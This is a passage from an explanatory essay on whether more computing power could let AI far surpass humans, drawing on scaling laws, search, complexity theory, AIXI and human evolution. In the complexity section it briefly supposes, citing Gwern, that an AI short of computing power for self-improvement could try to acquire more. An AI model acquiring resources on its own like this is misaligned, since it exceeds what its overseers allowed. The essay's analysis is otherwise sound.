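One wire measurement is also evidence against treating Cannell's model as a lower limit for all wires. A commenter on his essay noted that 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data along 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end, or roughly 2 to 5 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell's model gives 10 for its most efficient wires and 100 for ordinary reliable ones. Ethernet cable is much thicker than the wires on a chip, so his figures may still be about right for chips.

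Even if Cannell is right about the brain's efficiency, an efficiency limit caps only the computing done per watt, and a machine can use more watts. Evolution had to fit the human brain into a body that runs on about 100 watts. In the discussion of his essay, Cannell estimated that about a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network on a megawatt. That is a kilowatt per copy, a hundred times the power a brain uses. He added that this hardly mattered, since human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use.

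Cannell's limit would mainly restrict speed. He calculated that an artificial brain built on the brain's own principles would use about 10 watts at the brain's maximum rate of about a thousand cycles a second, about 10 kilowatts at a million cycles and about 10 megawatts at a billion. At the highest of these rates it would do a year of human thought in about 30 seconds, but all 10 megawatts of heat would have to escape from a volume small enough for signals to cross it in time. He concluded that a machine on conventional hardware could have either a very large memory that runs slowly or a small one that runs fast.

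## Does more computing power produce more intelligence?

Data centres can already do more arithmetic than millions of brains, and nanocomputers might do far more. The argument that AI could become vastly more intelligent than humans also assumes that this arithmetic would produce intelligence. More computing power could let a machine think faster, run more copies of itself or think better, and each of these requires a different amount of it.

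### Speed and copies

If a machine thought a thousand times faster than a human, it would do about 2.7 years of human thinking in a day. Each step of its reasoning would be no better than a person's, but it would finish a thousand times sooner on any problem that needs only long, patient thought.

A thousand copies would do as much thinking in total, but they help only as far as the work divides. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, and *N* copies divide the rest perfectly, the project speeds up by a factor that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

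speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of a task is sequential, a hundred copies of an AI finish it about 50 times faster and a million copies about 100 times faster, which is close to the limit for any number of copies. One mind running a million times faster would not have this limit, because it would also do the sequential steps faster. For the same amount of computing, speed is therefore more useful than copies, although the memory limits of present chips make copies easier to get.

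Copies of an AI are most useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a thousand independent attempts and 99% with five thousand. But copies with the same training may share a blind spot, in which case even a million of them would all fail. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical AI systems would gain what human teams gain from having different specialists.

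A trained AI is also quick to copy. The essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that producing a world-champion Go player takes millions of children who try the game and more than 15 years of training, while copying a champion program takes only another computer.

Many fast copies of an AI might outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and so count as a superintelligence, even if no single copy was brilliant. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in that time. A million AI systems, each as able as one expert and ten times as fast, would do that much thinking in 11 days. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such systems would fall short of superintelligence. But this calculation covers only thinking, and the experts would have spent some of their ten years waiting for experiments.

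### What better thought costs

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage they call pretraining. The model's average prediction error, or loss, falls roughly as a power of the computing that goes into training. This is a scaling law:

error = A × C^(−a)

Here *C* is the number of FLOP in training, and *A* and *a* are constants that researchers fit to the data. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the computing cuts the error by about 7%. Halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computing, and halving it again multiplies that by 1,024 again, to about a million times the original amount. Genewein and colleagues note that such laws have predicted the performance of much larger models in the same family remarkably well, though simple versions have sometimes failed.

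A lower prediction error is not the same as more intelligence. To measure ability more directly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Their method gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and a model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On this scale, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

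capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The term *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. At that value, ten times the computing power adds about 0.39 units. A gain of 0.55 units, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, would take e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times the computing power if nothing else improved. Estimates of *k* for the three model families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the same gain could take from 16 to about 100 times the computing power.

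How poor these returns look depends on the measure. Capability on this scale closely tracks an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take to do them. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Together, the two relations imply that ten times the computing power lets a system complete tasks about four times as long.

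The same line gives a rough idea of how much nanocomputers could add. Calculations suggest that rod logic would do about 4,000 times as many FLOP per joule as Nvidia's B200 chip. With the same algorithms and energy, that would raise capability by 1.4 units. The best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so this would equal about two and a half years of recent progress, or the ability to handle tasks some 170 times as long. Reversible link logic, at 400 million times the B200's efficiency, would equal about six years. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the models that Ho and colleagues fitted, but they suggest that even an enormous improvement in hardware would add only a modest number of years of progress unless software can make better use of it.

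### Computing or algorithms?

Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast the software has been improving. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.3 units a year, a little more than half of the total gain. This means the computing needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The formula predicts the other 0.25 units a year if training compute grows about 4.5 times a year, the rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives for notable training runs since 2010.

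Newer evidence attributes a larger share of AI progress to algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than five times the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, from 2023. On Ho and colleagues' fitted line, a fivefold increase in computing adds less than 0.3 units, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate. The models were three years of progress apart, so computing for the final training run can explain only a small part of the improvement.

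Much of the rest came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, which works through problems at length before answering, but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Test settings varied between models, so small differences mean little. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later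 training and from reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning also takes computing, though. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing they use. An improvement that leaves the pretraining loss unchanged therefore still takes computing. The total for a final training run also excludes the experiments that found the better method, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

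An essay by the research group Epoch AI questions whether gains from software can be separated from gains from computing power. Epoch's best guess is that software progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of performance about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two models' designs are not that different. The essay suggests that better training data may account for much of the gain and that some algorithms help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than the older LSTM design to reach the same error at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is far outside the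 range tested.

If this is right, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from running a few good algorithms with far more computing. More computing would then help a machine with the right software more than the straight line implies, and better software would help a machine less if it could not get more computing.

### Why brute force fails

Chess shows how much the value of computing depends on software. A player in the middle of a game typically has about 30 legal moves. A program that examines every possibility must check about 30ᵈ sequences to search *d* turns ahead, counting each side's moves separately, which is 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences for ten turns. A computer a million times faster would search only four turns further, because 30⁴ is 810,000, and one ten billion times faster would search about seven further. A whole game of 80 turns has about 10¹¹⁸ possible sequences, so no computer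 will ever check them all.

Programs can do much better by ignoring most of the tree. One standard method stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already found. If the program happens to try the best moves first, this cuts the number of sequences to roughly its square root, so looking ten turns ahead takes about 24 million sequences. A program with good enough judgement to consider only three moves in each position would need 59,049. Better judgement also makes extra computing power more useful, because a millionfold increase in speed lets this program look between 12 and 13 turns further ahead instead of four.

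Genewein and colleagues make the same point about intelligence in general. In theory, prediction is a search through possible explanations and planning is a search through possible actions, so more computing power allows more search and gives better results. But in practice, blind search fails on almost everything except toy problems, and the breakthroughs have come from making search more efficient.

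More computing can also improve a program's judgement, if the program has a way to learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, a search explored them, and the network trained on the results so that it could guide the next search better. This worked because a program can use the rules of a board game to generate unlimited, exact practice. In a field where practice means growing cells or testing materials, extra computing cannot produce experience so easily.

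Assumptions that rule out most possibilities make search more efficient, but they may also rule out the best one, and then no amount of computing will find it. Today's reasoning models do better with more computing per question, but the gains level off fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that continued progress in individual systems will need new ideas as well as more computing, unless groups of AI systems turn out to be much more intelligent than their members.

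### Are the problems simply too hard?

Some critics argue that the difficulty of the problems themselves limits what more computing power can achieve. Computational complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, it grows so fast that the best known exact methods soon become impractical. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

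Gwern collects several versions of this objection. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them will always have work.

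Naam's 70% doesn't follow from his own assumption. The team, with an intelligence of 1, built an AI with an intelligence of 2. Under the square law, a designer twice as able should reach a level √2 times as high, or about 2.8, which is 41% better than itself. The next AI would reach about 3.4, and the sequence would level off at 4. So a square law can make self-improvement level off if the resources for each round stay fixed, but it does not make the AI's successors worse. Gwern adds that an AI could match itself with almost no effort by copying its own program, and that the assumption of fixed resources is doubtful because an AI that needed more computing power for the next step could try to acquire it.

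Gwern replies more generally that the theory concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, which a useful machine rarely needs. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have found exact answers for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when someone paints lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision works well.

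Complexity also limits both humans and machines. Physicists and computer scientists are no more able than a computer to solve a problem that takes 10¹¹⁸ steps, and machines now beat every human at chess and Go, which belong to some of the hardest classes of problem. Machines are also producing results in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that underlies many estimates of how hard computational problems are. A refutation would not make the problems easy, but it would mean that some of the assumed limits were too strict.

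Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The formula counts a draw as half a win, so the true chance of winning a match may be somewhat different, but the advantage still grows with the number of games. Businesses, armies and investors compete over many rounds as well.

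These replies refute the claim that complexity keeps AI near the human level, but they don't show how much better than humans a machine would be at any particular task. Genewein and colleagues add that theory seldom helps answer that question, because for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

### The theoretical ceiling

In symbols, the Legg-Hutter score is

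score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all tasks that a computer could pose. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect from it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on this scale.

1. AIXI treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world.
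2. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit the facts, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.
3. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the weight of the others.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the remaining hypotheses.

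AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful later, so it needs no separate rule for curiosity. No agent can beat its average performance, though a specialised program can beat it on a narrow set of tasks.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, and no procedure can work out in general which programs will ever finish. Programs can approximate AIXI, and the approximations improve with more computing, so in theory computing alone is enough to reach the top of the intelligence scale. But Genewein and colleagues explain that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence, much like a chess program that searches blindly.

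Nothing in this theory singles out the human level, so it gives no reason to expect a ceiling there. It also doesn't show how much room there is above that level. The average covers all computable worlds, including countless ones nobody will ever meet, whereas evolution fitted people to this one. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that could be enough to matter in practice. Above all, AIXI has unlimited computing power. An agent with a gigawatt of nanocomputers might be far above humans and still nowhere near AIXI, or it might not be far above humans at all.

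Even unlimited computing power doesn't remove the need for experiments. AIXI is a theoretical agent with no limit on computation. Its method of prediction makes the fewest errors on average of any method, but it still has to observe the world. If two hypotheses make identical predictions about everything it has seen so far, it can only prefer the simpler one until a new observation separates them.

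The original theory also places AIXI outside the world it models, because its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI is not one. This makes the theory hard to apply to a machine that redesigns itself. A 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues places the agent inside its environment, along with other agents of the same kind.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report by Genewein and colleagues, proposes a more specific reason why more computing power might stop producing better thought. Current AI systems learn mainly from human writing, which already divides the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can recombine these concepts but cannot discover new ones, because discovery requires an agent that can connect its experience of the physical world to symbols. On this view, AI could be superhuman in speed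 and memory but still limited to human concepts.

The report illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but the only science in the text predates Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

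The thought experiment may show that discoveries need new data, which AIXI would need too, rather than that computation cannot form concepts. People who had only those texts, and no new instruments or measurements, would probably not have found general relativity either. Humanity took centuries to find it, and built telescopes, clocks and laboratories along the way.

AlphaZero is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, since it became superhuman at chess with no human games to copy. But it had a perfect simulation of its small world and did not have to decide which features of nature are worth naming. Recent machine proofs in mathematics are also hard to interpret, because a machine might find a proof by combining known ideas much faster than any person could, without inventing a concept.

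Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways around the barrier, if it exists. AI systems might learn concepts directly from sensor data and from acting in the world, which would probably require developers to train them differently. Or each system might stay near the human level while large, fast groups of them became far more capable together. Progress by the first route would depend on the pace of physical experiments, because a new concept is useful only if it predicts what happens. The second route would need no new concepts, but its gains would be limited by how far the work could be divided among the systems.

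## What does the gap between humans and chimpanzees show?

People who expect AI to far surpass humans often cite human evolution because it is the only known case in which modest changes to a brain led to an enormous gain in ability. Their analogy has four steps.

1. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, which is recent for evolution.
2. Since then, the human brain has grown to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its wiring has changed by an unknown amount.
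3. Humans now dominate the planet, and chimpanzees are an endangered species.
4. Engineers, or a machine that redesigns itself, could change an artificial mind by far more than evolution changed the brain. The result might therefore be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) put the number of living chimpanzees at about 100,000 and calculated that that many humans are born in about eight hours.

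The fourth step follows only if better individual brains produced the gain. Humans may instead owe most of their power to language and to knowledge that billions of people have shared and built up, in which case a machine with a much larger mind would not gain as much again. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore leaves open whether a single human is radically better than an ape on particular measures of ability.

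### Brains in numbers

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. It also reports that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another ape's, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. Still, the familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees are almost genetically identical is a poor guide to how much the brain changed.

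The average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's is a third to a quarter of that, or about 340 to 450. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language, though the averages of the three studies compared in *The uniqueness of the human brain* range from 10 to 21 billion. A chimpanzee's cortex has an estimated 8 billion, so humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons, or between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many if those averages mark the range.

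The total number of neurons matters less than where they are. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex.

The human cortex has more neurons than that of other great apes but otherwise looks much like it, with the same layers and proportions of cell types. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* suggests that humans have more copies of the same modules. The prefrontal cortex, which many scientists associate with planning, holds only about 8% of the cortex's neurons, close to the share in comparable areas of a mouse's brain. For these reasons, *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* attributes human abilities mainly to the number of neurons.

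These findings seem to support the analogy, because they suggest that evolution mostly enlarged an existing design. But neuron counts don't measure how neurons connect, which is where a better algorithm would show up. A rough comparison with AI also suggests that size alone can't explain the difference. On Ho and colleagues' fitted line for language models, tripling the computing power adds about 0.18 units of capability, or four months of recent progress. If brains followed the same rule, tripling their size would explain very little of the gap.

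### Bigger brains or better algorithms?

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that improved algorithms account for most of the difference. Evolution can change an organ's size quickly under strong selection pressure, so he reasoned that if an ape's brain had only needed to be four times larger to become a human one, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did.

Yudkowsky drew a second conclusion from the energy that brains use. Suppose a mutation allows the brain, which takes about 20% of the body's energy, to do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would keep the saving and the brain would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years. He inferred that better algorithms had made each additional neuron more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light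 that they spend more on it.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees shows only that the benefits of a larger brain did not fall off sharply, and Yudkowsky admitted that it does not quantify them. Richer food is another possible explanation. If our ancestors found it, energy became easier to get, and the benefits of a larger brain could have outweighed its energy use without any better algorithm.

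The fossils are evidence against one pessimistic model of AI, in which every steady gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Evolution got from ape to human by making the brain three or four times larger, not a hundred times. But evolution also improved the brain's software, so the fossils are compatible with poor returns to hardware alone. Yudkowsky suggested that better algorithms and more hardware might each increase the value of the other, so that adding computing power could make an AI's self-improvement self-sustaining. He saw no way to estimate how likely that was.

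Other evidence suggests that a larger brain brings little by itself. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores, and part of that may be due to childhood nutrition or disease. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had a brain less than twice the normal size. Human heads might have stopped growing because larger ones make childbirth dangerous, but Yudkowsky doubted that this was a hard limit, since some people have unusually large heads without harm to their mothers.

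The number of descendants people have is also an imperfect measure of how well they think. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* describes two hypotheses about why the human brain grew so fast. One is that people needed larger brains to outwit one another, so each gain raised the standard for everyone else. The other is that they needed larger brains to learn a growing stock of cultural knowledge. If the first is right, a slightly cleverer person might have had many more descendants without being much better at anything except competing with other people. The brain's growth would then be weak evidence about how much a larger mind would help with science.

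### Did improvement get harder?

If each improvement to a mind makes the next one harder to find, self-improvement should slow down. Yudkowsky looked for signs of this in the fossil record. By his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Brain size grew at a roughly steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period. If improvement had become much harder, the later stage should have taken far longer, and other species should have begun to catch up, but none did.

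Evolution may have worked harder on brains in the later stage, however, because the more our ancestors lived by their wits, the more their survival depended on them. The apparent steadiness could then hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's answer uses two standard results from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then approximately

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

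time to spread = 2 ln(N)/s generations

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading and would take about 875 generations to do so, or some 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and would take more than 600,000 years. If the benefits of successive mutations had dwindled, brain evolution would nearly have stopped. It did not, so the benefit of each step must have stayed fairly large. This limits how far the returns in survival and reproduction could have fallen, but the returns in intelligence may have been different.

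Six million years is about 240,000 generations. By the same formulas, that is enough time for only about 270 mutations with a 3% advantage if each had to wait for the one before it to spread. Any number of independent mutations could have spread at the same time, but machinery in which each part depends on the previous one had little time to develop. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the human brain resembles an enlarged chimpanzee brain and has no entirely new organs.

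Luck could also make the step from ape to human look easier than it was, but the step was probably not an extremely unlikely one. If intelligence almost never evolves, only the inhabitants of the rare planets where it did can study its history. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, explained the effect with burglars who must pick five locks in five hours, although each lock takes ten hours or more on average. Nearly all fail. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however hard it was, so their times don't show which was hardest. By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence should be spread fairly evenly over the roughly four billion years of life on Earth. The step from ape to human took about six million years, or 0.15% of that, which is probably too short for it to be one of them.

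### Language and shared knowledge

Even if evolution could easily turn an ape into a human, the resulting gains may have come from a change that can happen only once, an objection Yudkowsky raised himself. If our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, an AI cannot cross it again. Humans also greatly outnumber chimpanzees and can talk, so any part of the Moon landing that is due to population and language is not evidence for the power of one brain.

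In reply, he argued that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, so individual intelligence must have been necessary too. Humans may also have come only a small part of the way to perfect communication. Thousands of copies of Einstein that shared their thoughts perfectly, as AI systems might, would communicate far better than any human team. But the first 1% of that progress might have brought most of the benefit, since going from sharing nothing to sharing a little could matter more than everything afterwards. Printing is evidence against this, because it seems to have done more for civilisation than a small improvement on writing should have.

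Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans are better than other apes at thinking in general or mainly at learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, they gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to pull something within reach. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture or copying the solution to a puzzle.

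On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were correct about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. Chimpanzees did better than the children on some of these tasks, including the one that required using a tool. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special early talent for learning from other people, which gives them access to their culture's knowledge.

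This supports the cultural explanation only in part, because the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers so that school would not affect the results, but they therefore could not test what a fully grown human brain can do. A toddler who matches a ten-year-old ape at physical reasoning may later reach a much higher level. The experimenter was also human, so the children were reading the signals of their own species and the apes were not, although the apes had grown up around people.

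Later studies have narrowed the social gap somewhat. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* cites experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be, as if they understood the mistake. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform about as well as great apes on similar physical and social tests. A raven's brain is much smaller than an ape's, so either size matters little for these skills or the tests are too simple to show what large brains are for.

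### How well animals copy

Many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented alone, an ability that would let each generation build on the last. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave each group a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. In three months, none of the chimpanzees worked out how to do this. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 others learned to do it, all after watching another chimpanzee, but many others watched often and never learned. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially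 learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found a similar ability in bumblebees using a two-step puzzle box.

So the ability to learn an unfamiliar skill by watching did not first appear in humans, and the gap in culture may be one of accuracy and scale. A simple calculation shows how much accuracy could matter. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the average number of successful copies before one fails is

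p / (1 − p)

A skill copied with 90% accuracy survives for 9 copies, with 95% accuracy for 19, and with 99% accuracy for 99. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that describes research by Lewis and Laland on this effect, suggests that gradual improvements in memory and social skill could therefore have made culture suddenly more valuable.

By this measure an AI could go much further than people, because copying a program preserves its skills exactly. But books already preserve much of human knowledge, so perfect copying would mainly help with what people find hard to write down, such as an experienced scientist's judgement.

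### A missing piece, or a target that evolution never aimed at

 

*The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, proposes as a rule of thumb that each doubling of resources yields roughly the same gain. For example, each doubling of computing power raises a chess program's rating by about the same amount. Human evolution seems to break the rule, because a threefold increase in brain size took our ancestors from a small niche to mastery of the world. The post explains this by arguing that apes already had excellent vision, movement and social reasoning, and lacked only the ability to think in symbols. Once evolution supplied that ability, the others became far more useful. The post concludes that AI has no comparable gap to fill, because computers have always been good with symbols and researchers have worked on every other promising ability.

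The explanation of the human leap is plausible, but the conclusion about AI is weaker. AI systems' abilities are still very uneven, as AlphaFold shows. Nobody has a complete list of the abilities that make up intelligence, so researchers can't be sure they have included them all.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason not to expect a sudden leap. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for success in their own way of life, not for technology, science or the ability to pass on knowledge, and that an individual gains little by teaching the next generation. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers are always looking for usefulness, so they should find such changes early and make steadier progress. The argument concerns how fast AI would improve and sets no limit on how intelligent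 it could become.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives 50% odds that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and 30% odds that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to AI. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 15%. The post points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers also leave the details of modern AI systems to automatic training, and if they can't specify exactly what they want, they may miss a valuable ability, much as evolution did.

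In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he concluded that some fairly small change must improve ability in a great many fields at once. He agreed that progress should look somewhat different when engineers aim for general ability directly, but he saw no reason to assume it would be smooth.

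So far, language models have improved in a series of steps on Ho and colleagues' scale, without a leap comparable to the one from chimpanzees to humans. That fits Christiano's expectation better. A leap could still come later, and even a small step in test scores could have large effects.

### Can a human understand anything a machine can?

Some people think humans have already crossed the last threshold. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a "General Intelligence Theorem" states that any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable, which is why the book has no superintelligences. The physicist David Deutsch similarly describes people in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, a machine might be faster than a person and have more memory, but it could not have a thought that a person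 could never understand.

The idea is based on the theory of computation. A very simple machine can carry out any calculation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the machine's rules, and so can carry out any reasoning that a computer can.

Hall asked the slightly different question of whether some level of learning ability allows a mind to improve itself without limit. He found reasons to doubt it, because every animal seems to have a limit to what it can learn, and early self-improving programs, such as AI researcher Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, soon stopped making progress.

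Hall was more impressed by the scientific community, which has no obvious limit on what it can learn in the long run. Individual scientists have fixed ideas and die, but others try different assumptions until some fit. He added that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours but barely changed their technology for 100,000 years, which suggested to him that modern humans had acquired a new, general ability to learn. He concluded that machines would differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively", though he suspected that the average individual fell just short of the threshold.

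A difference in quantity can be so large that a person could follow a machine's reasoning in principle but never in practice. Suppose a person works through the arithmetic of a brain-sized network by hand, at one operation every ten seconds. If the network uses 10¹⁵ operations for each second of thought, working through one second would take about 300 million years. Writing out the strengths of its 10¹⁴ synapses, at 500 to a page, would fill a stack of paper about 20,000 kilometres high.

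Yudkowsky objects that following the rules isn't the same as understanding. Someone who could not learn linear algebra might, given endless time and patience, simulate von Neumann on paper, but only the simulation would understand linear algebra. He adds that an immortal mouse would also pass this test, since most complex systems can carry out any computation given enough time. Passing it therefore does not show that nothing could be more intelligent than humans.

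Even on Hall's view, an AI's advantage in speed would, in competition or research, be hard to tell apart from a difference in kind. He calculated that a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. If universality is true, people could eventually understand whatever such a machine discovered, but they might need centuries to catch up with one year of its work.

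### From a better brain to power over the world

Human evolution shows that a mind can go from an ape's abilities to a human's without a vast increase in hardware, and that blind trial and error can produce this change. It is much weaker evidence that a similar gain is possible beyond human intelligence, because the change has happened only once. Yudkowsky doubts that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. He lists abilities that people lack, such as rewriting their own code, moving onto larger hardware and running long chains of reasoning without error. Each is a real advantage, but fossils can't show how much intelligence it would add.

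Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find the route easier than evolution did, because they can plan a whole design before building it. If they took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match modern humans, since evolution had made most of the progress by the earlier point. But AI has not followed evolution's route. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky described the language model GPT-3 as less deeply general than a chimpanzee, although it could handle a huge range of problems in human writing. The time evolution took to get from one level to another is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers will take.

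Humans also gained power over the world long after their brains evolved. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for thousands more before anyone built an engine. Knowledge, population and tools had to accumulate first. An AI that has learned from human writing would start with much of that knowledge, so it would not have to wait as long. It would still need time to discover what nobody has written down and to build new tools.

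## Can an AI that improves its own software keep accelerating?

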